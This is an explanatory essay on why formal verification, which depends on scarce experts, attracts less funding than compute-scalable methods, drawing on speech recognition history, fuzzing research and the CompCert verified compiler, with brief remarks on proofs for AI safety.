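# Why methods that depend on experts lose funding to methods that scale with compute, and what this means for verifiable AI safety

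## Formal verification, expert labour and the meaning of "underfunded"

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, usually a program or a computer chip, meets a written specification, which states precisely what the system must or must not do. It is one of a family of techniques called formal methods, which describe systems in mathematical notation and reason about them with proofs or exhaustive checks. Researchers were verifying programs with software help by the early 1970s. Half a century later the practice remained rare, and according to Wayne's *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, even most people who build high-assurance software, such as that in medical devices and aircraft, do without it. The usual explanation is that proofs need specialists, who are scarce. Some AI researchers now want AI systems to come with proofs of safety, an approach called guaranteed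 safe AI. Whether that work is underfunded depends on what a proof about software delivers and on what "underfunded" means.

### What a proof about a program shows

Take a program of one line. It receives two whole numbers, *low* and *high*, and returns the number halfway between them, rounded down:

`mid = (low + high) / 2`

Programmers use this line in binary search, the standard way to find an entry in a sorted list. The search checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot hold the entry, and repeats. If the line returns a number outside the range, the program looks outside the list and can crash. So a reasonable specification is that for all whole numbers with 0 ≤ *low* ≤ *high*, the result satisfies *low* ≤ *mid* ≤ *high*.

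A test runs the line on particular numbers. Given 10 and 20, it returns 15, which shows that it works for 10 and 20. A programmer can also use fuzzing, in which a machine generates millions of inputs and watches for failures. Fuzzing finds many bugs, but it cannot show that none remain. With ordinary 32-bit integers, there are about 2.3 billion billion permitted pairs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 73 years.

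A proof covers every pair at once. Because *low* ≤ *high*, the sum *low* + *high* is at least 2 × *low* and at most 2 × *high*, so half the sum lies between *low* and *high*. Rounding down cannot push it below *low*, because *low* is a whole number.

But the line has a bug. The largest value a 32-bit integer can hold is 2,147,483,647. If *low* is 1.5 billion and *high* is 2 billion, their sum is too large and wraps round to about −795 million, and half of that is not a valid position in a list. Jon Bentley had proved a binary search with this line correct, and tested it, in the textbook *Programming Pearls*. The bug then went unnoticed for two decades, as the Google engineer Joshua Bloch recounted in *Extra, Extra* (2006). Bloch's version was in Java's standard library for about nine years before it broke someone's program. The algebra above is correct, but it applies to mathematical integers,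 which have no largest value, and not to the machine's. If the line is rewritten as *low* + (*high* − *low*) / 2, the proof holds for the machine's integers too, because no intermediate value exceeds *high*.

A specification can also be too weak. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) describes a function that should add one but subtracts one. It still meets its specification, which requires only that the input and output be whole numbers.

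A colleague's approval is poor evidence that a proof is sound, unless the proof is very short. Verification engineers therefore write proofs in a proof assistant, software such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or Lean, where each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small trusted program called the proof checker accepts or rejects the finished proof, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Lean has several checkers written in different programming languages (Lean, 2026), so nobody has to rely on a single one being free of bugs.

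The compression library lean-zip illustrates what must still be trusted after verification. AI agents built it and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data below a size limit returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a programmer then had another AI agent attack the code with 105 million fuzzing runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find a crash in an archive reader that nobody had verified and a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software that every Lean program depends on to run.

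### Four objects of proof

People use "verification" in connection with AI for four rather different things, and their prospects differ.

Mathematical theorems are the simplest case for formal verification, because the specification is the statement of the theorem and doesn't have to describe hardware, users or the outside world. Once a checker accepts the proof, the only remaining question is whether the statement and its definitions express what the mathematician meant.

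For ordinary code such as a compiler or an operating system kernel, the proof also depends on assumptions about the hardware and the software underneath. The difficulty of writing the specification ranges from easy to hopeless. "Never change the meaning of a program" is a workable requirement for a compiler, but Wayne asks how anyone would express "distinguish parks from birds" mathematically.

The software and hardware around an AI system are technically similar to other software and hardware, but they matter for AI safety. They include the servers that run a model and the barriers that separate one customer's data from another's. The computer scientist Alastair Donaldson (2026), who is building verified software for serving language models, points out that such software has an unusually clean specification. The model's next token (a word or piece of a word) is a fixed mathematical function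 of its internal numbers and the preceding text, and the server has to compute that function. A proof that it does so doesn't establish whether the resulting answer is true or harmful.

That leaves the behaviour of the AI model itself, which emerged from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Some properties can still be stated precisely. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro et al., 2025) discusses one of them, robustness, which requires that a tiny change to an image's pixels not change the network's classification. Nobody has a comparable formula for "never helps anyone do serious harm". Guaranteed safe AI proposals try to get round this by proving safety relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that this only moves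 the problem, since someone must still show that the world model matches the world. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, an essay that favours proofs for the infrastructure around AI, calls proofs about the learned component a nonstarter.

Nora Ammann, in the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI*, is more hopeful about narrower systems. A network that controls a power grid has a goal that engineers can write down (keep the grid stable), and a second trained object can serve as a certificate that is hard to find but easy to check. This seems a reasonable bet for controllers, but it does little for a general-purpose chatbot, which lacks a specification.

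### The expert-supply hypothesis

A method is expert-dependent if its progress is limited mainly by the time of specially trained people, and compute-scalable if it improves predictably when someone buys more computing power and data. Formal verification has been expert-dependent for most of its history. The hypothesis is that this dependence alone reduces its funding. A funder who wants to spend a large sum quickly will prefer methods that can use more compute, because chips take months to buy while verification experts take years to train.

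Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, starts from the identity that, if people are the only input, research spending equals the number of researchers times their wage. If the number cannot rise, every extra pound goes into wages and no extra research happens. Real supply is not quite that rigid. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found from American wage data that a significant fraction of extra government R&D spending went into higher pay, enough that the usual estimates of its effectiveness may be 30 to 50% too high. This work covers scientists and engineers in general, so applying it to verification is an extrapolation.

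*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) puts the number of people who can write formal proofs for large systems at "maybe a few hundred", which it calls a wild guess. In *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025), 19 of 29 practitioners interviewed said that the expertise required hinders adoption. But *How Long Does It Take to Become an Effective User?*, from the makers of the ACL2 proof tool, estimates that a suitable graduate needs several months. Perhaps it takes years to learn to lead a large proof, but less time to learn to contribute to one.

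A toy model with invented numbers illustrates the consequences. A verification expert costs £0.25 million a year and produces 2 units of benefit, and 200 experts are available. Each £1 million of compute, spent on a rival method, produces 3 units. Verification produces 8 units per £1 million until spending reaches £50 million, when all 200 experts are employed. The model assumes that benefit is proportional to the number of experts. This assumption has some support, as *Productivity for proof engineering* found strong linear relationships between person-weeks and length of proof across nine related projects.

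| Yearly budget | All on verification | All on compute | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10m | 80 units | 30 units | 80 units (all verification) |
| £50m | 400 units | 150 units | 400 units (all verification) |
| £500m | 400 units | 1,500 units | 1,750 units (£50m verification, £450m compute) |

A funder who puts all £500 million into verification gets the same 200 people at £2.5 million each. The best split gives verification a tenth of the money, although verification is well over twice as productive per pound as compute. But a funder who wants a single large programme will give all the money to compute and none to verification, which produces 250 fewer units than the best split.

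Now suppose the funder can train people, which takes four years and costs £0.5 million per expert. Ten years after starting, an expert has worked for six years, cost £2 million in total and produced 12 units. That is 6 units per £1 million, twice the return on compute. After only five years the figure is 2.7, slightly worse than compute. So a funder who must show results within five years buys chips, and one who can wait ten trains people, even if they agree entirely about the merits of the two methods.

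Funders can also reduce the need for experts. DARPA, the American defence research agency, announced a programme in *Show Us the Proof* (2023) to build tools for engineers without training in formal methods. The model also assumes that people write the proofs. When AI writes them, compute lets each expert produce more, and verification starts to use compute as well. ARIA, a British public research funder, expects teams of two to four people to budget up to £200,000 for compute per eight-week cycle in its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026).

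### Three meanings of "underfunded"

"Underfunded" sometimes means that a method gets less money than its rivals. This is the easiest claim to check but the least informative, because a method can get less than its rivals even when the money is split in the best way. In the toy model, the best split of £500 million gives compute nine times as much as verification.

"Underfunded" can also mean that a field gets less than it could use. If grants covered only 120 of the 200 experts, 80 people who could be writing useful proofs would be doing something else. Members of almost any field can say that it is underfunded in this sense. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a chapter by researchers who work on verification, argues that research in formal methods should be "adequately funded", but being able to use more money does not show that a field should get it.

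In the sense that matters to a funder, a method is underfunded if a pound moved to it from its present use would do more good. Once all 200 experts in the toy model have work, spending another pound on hiring them would not do more good, because it would only raise their pay. Spending it on training more experts might. Romer drew the same lesson for science policy and proposed subsidising the supply of scientists and engineers instead of the demand for them.

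Such a shortfall is structural if it comes from how funders and buyers decide rather than from a sound judgement of merit. Short deadlines would be one cause. Kleppmann mentions another on the buyers' side, which is that users bear the losses from a bug, while the developer would have to pay for the proof.

### The rival hypothesis

Perhaps formal verification gets little funding because it delivers little for the money. Wayne, who specialises in formal methods, makes a similar argument about full proofs of ordinary code. Wayne argues that getting software 99% right is far cheaper than getting it completely right, and that the last step is a waste of money for most of the industry. Wayne cites a Microsoft project that produced 5,000 lines of verified code in 3.7 person-years, or about four lines a day. The operating system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years, and Trustworthy Systems' *Proof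 Statistics* lists 200,000 lines of proof for its 8,700 lines of C.

Some practitioners share the doubt. Ten of the 29 people interviewed by Brugger and colleagues said that the cost of verification relative to its benefit was a barrier, and one called it "ridiculously expensive". Most of the participants were researchers and many build verification tools, so any bias would probably favour verification.

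Donaldson worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years before turning to fuzzing, which in his words "just works". He blames the difficulties of formal methods on four problems of scale: proofs are enormously long, automatic methods have hard limits, tools work poorly with real programming languages, and expert teams are difficult to build. Only the last is a shortage of experts in the strict sense. Money could plausibly help with long proofs and poor tools, but it would help much less with the limits of automatic methods, because the number of states a system can be in typically grows exponentially with the number of its parts.

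The two hypotheses are hard to separate because scarce labour is one reason proofs cost so much. Interviews and surveys do not settle the question. The interviewees named both expertise and cost as barriers, and *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) cites surveys in which experts put engineers' lack of training and poorly maintained tools among the top obstacles.

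Behaviour is better evidence. If experts are the bottleneck, new grants should push up their wages and leave posts unfilled. If experienced proof engineers lost their jobs for lack of money, that would count against a shortage of people, but it wouldn't rule out that funders are misjudging the method. Companies that bear the losses from their own failures also provide evidence. When such a company pays for proofs that no regulator requires, it presumably finds them worth the price, but if such companies try proofs and give them up, that supports the rival hypothesis.

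Another check is to look at fields where a method that scales with compute displaced one that depends on experts. If the new method also produced better results on the same task, funding moved because the method was better. The most direct test would be a fall in the price of expert labour. If AI makes proofs cheap, the expert-supply hypothesis implies that buyers and funders will take up much more verification. If they don't, the obstacle is something else, most likely that nobody can write the specifications or that few people need the guarantees.

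## Speech recognition and fuzzing: two fields where methods needing fewer experts won

In the early 1970s, most speech recognition researchers tried to program linguists' knowledge into computers. Over the following decades, the field turned to systems that learned from recordings and text, and funding shifted to them too. Some software verification researchers similarly moved from proofs to fuzzing. Both changes favoured methods that needed fewer experts, but the new method clearly did the same job better only in speech recognition.

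### The American speech programme of the 1970s

DARPA began its Speech Understanding Research programme in 1971 and committed $3 million a year for five years, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Lawrence Roberts, who directed the agency's computing office, wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. Advisers proposed a more modest goal, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, a restricted group of speakers and no background noise. The system had to understand more than 90% of sentences.

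*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues) describes one of the entries from Carnegie Mellon University. Hearsay-II consisted of separate programs called knowledge sources. One sorted stretches of sound into phonetic classes, others proposed syllables and words, and others checked grammar. They posted their guesses, each with a credibility rating, to a shared database called the blackboard. If the sound could have been "till" or "tell", or "rings" or "brings", the blackboard held all the candidates until a program working on whole phrases found evidence for one.

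Harpy, from the same university, used much of the same knowledge in a different way. Its builders compiled a single network from the grammar, the pronunciations and the rules for how neighbouring words run together. Every path through the network was a permitted sentence. For the 1,011-word task, the network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile. Harpy searched it for the path that best matched the sound, keeping at each step only the best path so far and those that scored close to it.

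The final results, from 1976, looked like this:

| System | Words that could come next, on average | Sentences misunderstood |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Carnegie Mellon) | 33 | 5% |
| Hearsay-II (Carnegie Mellon) | 33 or 46, depending on the grammar | 9% or 26% |
| HWIM (Bolt, Beranek and Newman) | 196 | 56% |
| SDC (Systems Development Corporation) | 105 | 76% |

These figures do not show how the methods rank. HWIM had to choose among about six times as many possible next words as Harpy, and the teams also used different speakers and recording conditions. Only Harpy and Hearsay-II were tested on the same data. Erman and colleagues wrote that researchers had no agreed way to correct for such differences.

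That gap affected funding. Harpy had met the target, and its co-developer Reddy wrote in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that the effort was one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget. But DARPA had not settled the details of the tests at the start, and some of its managers concluded that the programme had failed. The agency ended it without the planned five-year follow-up.

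### Counting instead of writing rules

Researchers were already trying a statistical approach. James Baker's Dragon system, which Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1974, got 51% of sentences wrong over a variety of tasks, compared with 69% for the earlier Hearsay-I. But Dragon was five to ten times slower. In 1975 James and Janet Baker moved to IBM, where Frederick Jelinek's group was working on the same idea.

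The idea is to treat recognition as a bet. For a recorded sound *A*, the system looks for the word sequence *W* that is most probable given *A*. By Bayes' rule, that is the sequence with the largest value of

P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*)

P(*A* | *W*) is the probability that someone saying *W* would produce the sound *A*. The system estimates it with a hidden Markov model, which represents a word as a chain of hidden states. Each state has a probability of producing each kind of sound and a probability of passing to the next state, and training adjusts these probabilities to fit a set of transcribed recordings. P(*W*) is the probability that someone would say those words. A simple way to estimate it is to count how often each word follows the two before it in a large collection of text.

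Suppose a recording fits "till Bob" better than "tell Bob" by 3 to 2, but "tell Bob" is nine times as common in the text (both numbers are invented). Multiplying gives "till Bob" a score of 3 × 1 and "tell Bob" a score of 2 × 9, so the system picks "tell Bob" by six to one. Nobody had to write a rule about the grammar of "till". With more text, the counts become more reliable and the system improves without any new linguistics. Jelinek made this point by joking that whenever he fired a linguist, the recogniser got better. The joke is listed in *The DARPA SUR Program*, an anonymous web history from KubeDojo.

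But the method needed a lot of computing time. The Bakers' program at IBM, which had a 1,000-word vocabulary, took about an hour on a mainframe to decode one sentence. They left IBM in 1979 and later founded Dragon Systems, which didn't release a general-purpose program for continuous speech until 1997, when desktop computers had become fast enough.

### How a shared score moves money

DARPA returned to speech recognition on a large scale in 1984. This time its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance. The arrangement, which people now call the common task method, works roughly as follows:

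1. The funder chooses a task and a measure. For transcription the usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "tell Bob the meeting is at nine" and the system prints "till Bob meeting is at nine", it has one wrong word and one missing word out of seven, a rate of 29%.
2. A neutral body collects recordings and has people transcribe them. It gives most of them to all the teams for training and holds some back. In DARPA's programme this body was the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
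3. Every team runs its system on the held-back recordings and returns the text.
4. The neutral body counts the errors and publishes one number per system.

A programme manager can now see that one system makes half as many errors as another without knowing what a hidden Markov model is, and can show whoever controls the budget a plot of the errors year by year. Scores from a neutral tester are also hard to fake, which was valuable in a field with a bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, a senior engineer at Bell Labs, had accused speech researchers of attracting money with glamour and deceit.

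The procedure suits methods that learn from data, although it doesn't require them. When the organisers release twice as many recordings, a team with a statistical system can retrain it and will usually make fewer errors, while a team that writes rules has to study the new recordings and think of new rules. Frequent scoring increases the statistical team's advantage, because a team that can retrain overnight can try many changes between tests. Speech researchers at first resented being tested twice a year, but were soon testing themselves every hour.

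Mark Liberman and Charles Wayne, the DARPA manager behind much of this testing, credit the approach with major advances in language technology, according to a summary of their article by AAAI, a scientific society for AI. They also credit steady multiyear funding, larger data sets and faster computers, so their account doesn't isolate the effect of the score. The National Research Council found that every participant quickly adopted the most successful techniques, which "may also have narrowed the scope of approaches taken". Under annual scoring, a method that would need five years of poor scores before overtaking the leader has little chance.

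### Two readings of the same history

The computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that the general method wins because it is better. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, which makes building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. This helps for a while, but computing power keeps getting cheaper, and in slightly more time than a typical project lasts, methods that can use more of it overtake the hand-built ones. Sutton gives chess, Go and computer vision as further examples and names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

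Speech recognition fits this account in the long run, but less well in the 1970s. Sutton describes the DARPA programme as a competition that statistical methods won. Reddy reports that Harpy, the system that met the programme's target, took its network structure from Dragon but dropped the Markov model's transition probabilities. People wrote its grammar and word-boundary rules. Erman and colleagues attributed its lead over Hearsay-II partly to a wider search, which supports Sutton, but also to better word-boundary rules and more tuning. Statistical systems won later, once computers could run them and shared tests could show the difference.

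*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives a less flattering explanation of such victories. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades because ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications they need, even though most of the necessary algorithms existed by 1989. Graphics chips, designed for video games, happened to be good at them. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

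The available software has also favoured expert-dependent methods. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers mostly programmed in LISP and Prolog, which suited logical rules but were awkward for neural networks. Hooker suggests that this helped keep rule-based AI popular for so long.

The two explanations are compatible, and which one fits depends on the case. Early statistical speech recognisers ran on general-purpose computers, as Hearsay-II and Harpy did. They needed more computing power rather than special chips, as Sutton's argument predicts. Luck with hardware explains much more of the later success of neural networks. Bad luck with hardware doesn't seem to have held back formal verification, since proof checkers and automatic solvers run well on ordinary processors. Sutton's argument explains its weakness better, because for most of its history, buying more machines did not reliably produce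 more proofs.

Hooker worries that commercial money now makes the hardware lottery harder to escape. A new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have customers. Capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for standard neural networks. Industry has also taken over some research funding from government. By 2017 it was paying the whole cost of an annual speech workshop named after Jelinek.

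This is evidence that unusual ideas have become more expensive to try, but not that AI research has lost good ones. Capsule networks may simply be worse. Hooker concedes that the data are limited, because nobody can observe how an idea would have done on different hardware. Counting papers would not settle the matter either, since researchers converge on a method both when it is the best one available and when it is the only one they can afford. Hooker also doubted in 2020 that making networks larger would keep improving results, and later results have fit Sutton's view better.

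### From proofs to fuzzing

Donaldson, the computer scientist who left formal methods for fuzzing, gives a first-hand account of both. His largest verification project, GPUVerify, began in 2011 and targeted kernels, which are programs that thousands of threads on a graphics chip run at the same time. A common bug in kernels is the data race, in which two threads use the same memory location in no fixed order and at least one of them writes to it. The result can then change from run to run.

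Checking thousands of threads together is infeasible. A race always involves exactly two threads, so GPUVerify checked two arbitrary ones and made only loose assumptions about what the others might do to shared memory. For example, if each thread writes only to the memory cell with its own number, two arbitrary threads never write to the same cell, which means no pair of threads does. For kernels with loops, GPUVerify also had to find invariants, which are facts that stay true on every pass through the loop. It generated many candidates, tested them with an automatic solver, and discarded those that failed until the rest could be proved together.

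The tool worked on most kernels in the public benchmark collections and found several real races. Rightware, a Finnish company, used it to verify its own benchmark suite and found a defect. But when the guessed invariants were not good enough, the tool gave a warning that looked just like one for a real bug. It also raised false alarms on kernels in which one thread's behaviour depended on data written by another. Switching solvers could change the running time greatly, and simplifying a kernel sometimes made it slower to verify, often for no apparent reason.

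Audiences also kept asking whether they could trust the compiler that turned a verified kernel into machine code. To find out, an undergraduate, Christopher Lidbury, built CLsmith, which generated random kernels and compared what different compilers did with them. It found more than 50 bugs, most of them in commercial compilers.

GraphicsFuzz extended the idea to shaders, the small programs that draw images on a screen. Shader languages do not fully specify the precision of arithmetic, so different graphics chips may correctly draw slightly different images, and a tester has no single correct image to compare against. GraphicsFuzz changed a shader in ways that should not affect its meaning, such as inserting code that never runs. It then ran the original and the changed version on the same device. If the two images differed visibly, the compiler had a bug.

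The technique found bugs in every combination of graphics chip and driver that the team tested. One bug let a malicious web page on a Samsung phone capture the contents of other browser tabs. Google bought the team's company in 2018, and the technique later supplied tests for the official suite that Vulkan graphics drivers must pass.

Donaldson says he finds formal methods more interesting than fuzzing, so his preference for fuzzing as a practical tool is probably not a matter of taste. But the graphics compilers he tested were full of bugs, which made fuzzing look especially effective.

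### Four problems of scale

Donaldson puts the difference down to the four problems of scale: proofs, algorithms, tools and teams.

An empirical study that Donaldson cites suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. The effort of writing a proof rises roughly in line with its length, so a statement twice as long would take about four times the work. A small flaw in a definition can also force major repairs across the proof, and each change to the program may require more repairs.

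Automatic algorithms avoid handwritten proofs but are limited by the number of possible states. Ten components with ten states each have 10 billion combinations. How much shortcuts help depends on the system's structure. If ten identical machines are all connected to one another, treating them as interchangeable can cut the work by a factor of up to 3.6 million, but if they are connected in a ring, the saving is only about tenfold. Solvers are also unstable. Renaming a variable can make a successful proof fail, and this kind of instability has affected Amazon's verified code.

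Tools lag behind real programming languages partly because researchers often develop a method on a toy language. Extending it to a real one takes a lot of work, which universities do little to reward. Teams are also hard to organise, because a small change in one person's code can break another person's proof.

| Problem | GPUVerify | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Automation spared users from writing proofs by hand | Needs no proofs |
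| Algorithms | Checking two threads helped, but solvers remained unpredictable | Tries some inputs and does not cover every state |
| Tools | Reused an existing compiler and verifier | Needs a generator of valid inputs |
| Teams | A narrow goal kept the team small | One undergraduate built CLsmith |

GPUVerify dealt reasonably well with three of the four but still ran into the limits of its algorithms. More verification experts would not obviously have removed those limits, so the case is some evidence against the expert-supply hypothesis. Donaldson expects AI to help with proofs, tools and teams but is less sure that it will fundamentally change the algorithmic limits.

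Fuzzing needs expertise too. The team had to work out which changes to a shader preserve its meaning, but they only had to do this once. Machines could then use those changes to test one compiler after another. Experts who write proofs by hand have to redo much of their work for each new program.

### Why bug counts are not a score

A word error rate estimates how often a recogniser will fail on similar speech, but a bug count provides no such estimate. Donaldson points out that the number of bugs a fuzzer finds depends as much on how reliable the program already was, and how much it had already been fuzzed, as on the quality of the fuzzer. When a fuzzer finds no bugs, the reason could be either a good program or a weak fuzzer.

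A fuzzing run that finds no failures supports a limited statistical guarantee. If 10 million random inputs cause no failure, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10 million inputs of the same kind would cause one. That may be enough for accidents, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Suppose a program fails only when a particular 32-bit number has one exact value. Ten million random tries would miss the bug 99.8% of the time, while an attacker who has read the code can send that value on the first attempt. A proof that covers that input rules out the failure, whether it would have been triggered by accident or by an attacker.

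So the move to fuzzing is weaker evidence against formal verification than the history of speech recognition is against handwritten rules. Statistical recognisers did the same job as their rivals with fewer errors, whereas fuzzing costs less than formal verification but is less complete, and many developers evidently find it good enough. A funder who compares the two by bugs found will also undervalue proof, because that count leaves out the bugs a proof has prevented.

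Funders of verification could still use part of the common task method. A funder could publish a set of specifications, ask teams to prove that programs meet them, and record how many proofs the checker accepts and how much each one cost. The funder would not need to understand the proofs. But someone would have to judge whether the specifications require the right things, because a proof checker cannot.

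## CompCert: a proved compiler and its small market

A compiler translates source code, written in a language such as C, into the machine code that a processor runs. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code prescribes. Donaldson counts it among the "islands of success" in formal methods. In 2021 its developers won the ACM Software System Award, a leading prize for software that comes out of research, but nearly all programmers use other compilers.

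### Why a compiler needs a proof

Compilers optimise programs as they translate them, by deleting useless calculations, reusing earlier results and keeping values in faster storage. A mistake in one of these optimisations can produce machine code that does something different from the source. If the compiler gives no warning, the error is called a miscompilation. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from GCC, a widely used free compiler. The version of GCC in one release of Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a five-line function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255, so that it returned true.

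Xavier Leroy argues in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009) that compiler bugs matter less for most software than for safety-critical software. Programmers usually test the compiled program, so their tests can catch the compiler's mistakes along with their own. Safety-critical software is different because engineers who prove something about a program nearly always prove it about the source code, and a miscompilation can make that proof worthless.

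### What the theorem promises

Leroy led the work on CompCert at Inria, the French public research institute for computer science. The theorem concerns a source program *S*, the compiled program *C* and a behaviour *B*. A behaviour records whether the program stops or runs forever, and every input and output along the way. In slightly simplified notation:

If Comp(*S*) = OK(*C*), and *S* runs with behaviour *B*, and *B* is not "going wrong", then *C* runs with behaviour *B*.

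The first condition allows the compiler to reject a program. A compiler that rejected everything would satisfy the theorem, so users still have to test whether CompCert accepts their code. "Going wrong" means performing an operation that C leaves undefined, such as writing to the third cell of a two-cell array. If the source program does that, the theorem gives no guarantee about the compiled program.

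The theorem also does not correct errors in the source program. CompCert's definition of C makes an integer sum wrap around when it is too large, so if someone compiles the faulty midpoint line from binary search, the machine code will compute the same negative number.

The 2009 version translated programs in 14 passes, through eight intermediate languages. For each pass, Leroy's team proved that every step of the program before the pass corresponds to a sequence of steps in the translated program with the same inputs and outputs. Chaining these results gives the theorem for the whole compiler.

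One pass of the compiler decides which variables can share a register, one of the processor's few very fast slots for single values. Two variables cannot share a register if the program still needs both values. Finding a good arrangement is difficult, and so is proving that a program for finding one is correct. Leroy avoided this hardest part of the proof by leaving that program unproved and instead proving a small checker, which aborts the compilation if it finds conflicting variables in the same register. A bug in the unproved program can therefore stop CompCert from working, but the checker will still reject any bad arrangement. Ammann's hope for power-grid controllers depends on the same difference between finding an answer and checking it.

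Several things remain outside the proof:

- The formal definitions of C and of the processor's instructions have to match the real ones.
- In 2009 the proof did not cover the parser, which reads the source text. A verified parser followed in 2014.
- CompCert still relies on ordinary tools to prepare the source text, to turn its assembly code (a readable form of machine code) into binary, and to link the pieces into one program.
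- The proof assistant Coq, and the software that turns CompCert's Coq code into a runnable program, could have bugs.

Monniaux and Boulmé examined these risks in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022). They cite an estimate that about one critical bug has been found in Coq each year. But for such a bug to do harm, CompCert's developers would have to trigger it by accident, and the result would have to be a wrong optimisation rare enough to escape testing, which they consider highly unlikely.

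### What the proof cost

Leroy reported 42,000 lines of Coq and about three person-years of work. The percentages in the paper give roughly these numbers:

| Part | Share | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler itself | 14% | 5,900 |
| Definitions of the languages | 10% | 4,200 |
| Proof | 76% | 31,900 |

CompCert has about 5.4 lines of proof for each line of compiler, compared with about 23 for each line of the seL4 kernel. One likely reason is that Leroy's team wrote the compiler in Coq's own programming language, so they could reason about it directly.

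By 2011 the development had grown to 50,000 lines and four person-years of work (Leroy, *Verifying a compiler*), and by 2018 it had reached 100,000 lines and six person-years (Kästner, Barrho and colleagues, *CompCert*). At the £0.25 million per person-year assumed in the toy model, six person-years would cost £1.5 million. That is a small sum for a tool that any number of companies can use, and neither the money nor the number of experts needed would deter a large funder.

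### Testing compilers with random programs

Yang and colleagues spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. Each generated program ends by printing a checksum, a number computed from its variables. The researchers compiled the same program with several compilers and compared the checksums. If one compiler's version printed a different checksum from the majority, that compiler probably had a bug. Lidbury later used the same method with CLsmith.

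The hard part was generating random programs with only one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of operation with no defined meaning and 52 cases in which the compiler may choose between several meanings. A program that contained either could give different results even if every compiler was correct. Avoiding them all while still using most of the language took 40,000 lines of code.

The team tested 11 compilers and reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the other major free compiler. Developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others.

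CompCert also had bugs, but in different places. Six miscompilations came from the front end, which the proof did not yet cover. In one of them, a function should have returned 1, because −1 is less than both 0 and 1, but the compiled code returned 0. Two other bugs came from the definition of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The assembler caught the oversized numbers. The team also found a handful of crashes, but it found no bugs in the optimising passes, where all the other compilers had them. Partly in response, Leroy extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, the team had found no miscompilation in the newest version after six years of processor time.

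CompCert probably has fewer bugs partly because it optimises less. But Csmith also found four bugs in GCC and 19 in LLVM that appeared with optimisation switched off, so simplicity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The Csmith results are some of the best evidence that proving ordinary software correct removes bugs, because outsiders looked for failures and found them only in code the proof did not cover or where its model of the processor was wrong.

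The same study also weakens the commercial case for CompCert. In a test with a million random programs, the share that LLVM miscompiled fell from about 0.2% in version 1.9 to 0.0002% in version 2.8. GCC 4.5 miscompiled about 0.005%. Developers had fixed the bugs that Csmith reported, so these rates are weak evidence about bugs that Csmith cannot trigger. Still, fuzzing improved these compilers, which are free to use.

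### Who paid, and who uses it

The French state paid for much of the early work, through Inria and a grant from the national research agency. According to *Formally verified compilation*, Inria agreed in 2014 to let AbsInt, a German company that sells analysis tools for safety-critical software, offer commercial licences. AbsInt now provides support and contributes to development. Non-commercial use is free.

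Airbus engineers evaluated CompCert before it was on sale. *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software* (2012), by Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues, describes a test on about 3,600 files, equivalent to a complete flight-control program. A code generator had assembled them from 145 standard blocks, such as filters and additions. Engineers normally switch off the compiler's optimisations so that each block turns into predictable machine code, which they can check thoroughly once. An optimiser would produce different code each time the block appeared. CompCert's proof covers all the variants, so the engineers could consider turning optimisation on. The longest time a task could take fell by 10.6% on average, and the code shrank by 13.8%.

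MTU, a German manufacturer of diesel engines that drive emergency generators at nuclear power stations, had a similar reason to switch. New bugs kept turning up in its old compiler. Each had to be assessed and sometimes required changes to the code, and the supplier could charge substantial fees for checking old versions. Kästner and colleagues report that CompCert cut the worst-case processor load by about 28% and the memory needed for temporary data by about 40%, again compared with a compiler with optimisation switched off. According to the reseller Indes, MTU qualified CompCert under the nuclear software standard in 2017 and saved development time and money, but Indes gives no figures for the savings. People who develop or sell CompCert helped write both the Airbus and the MTU papers, so independent measurements would be welcome.

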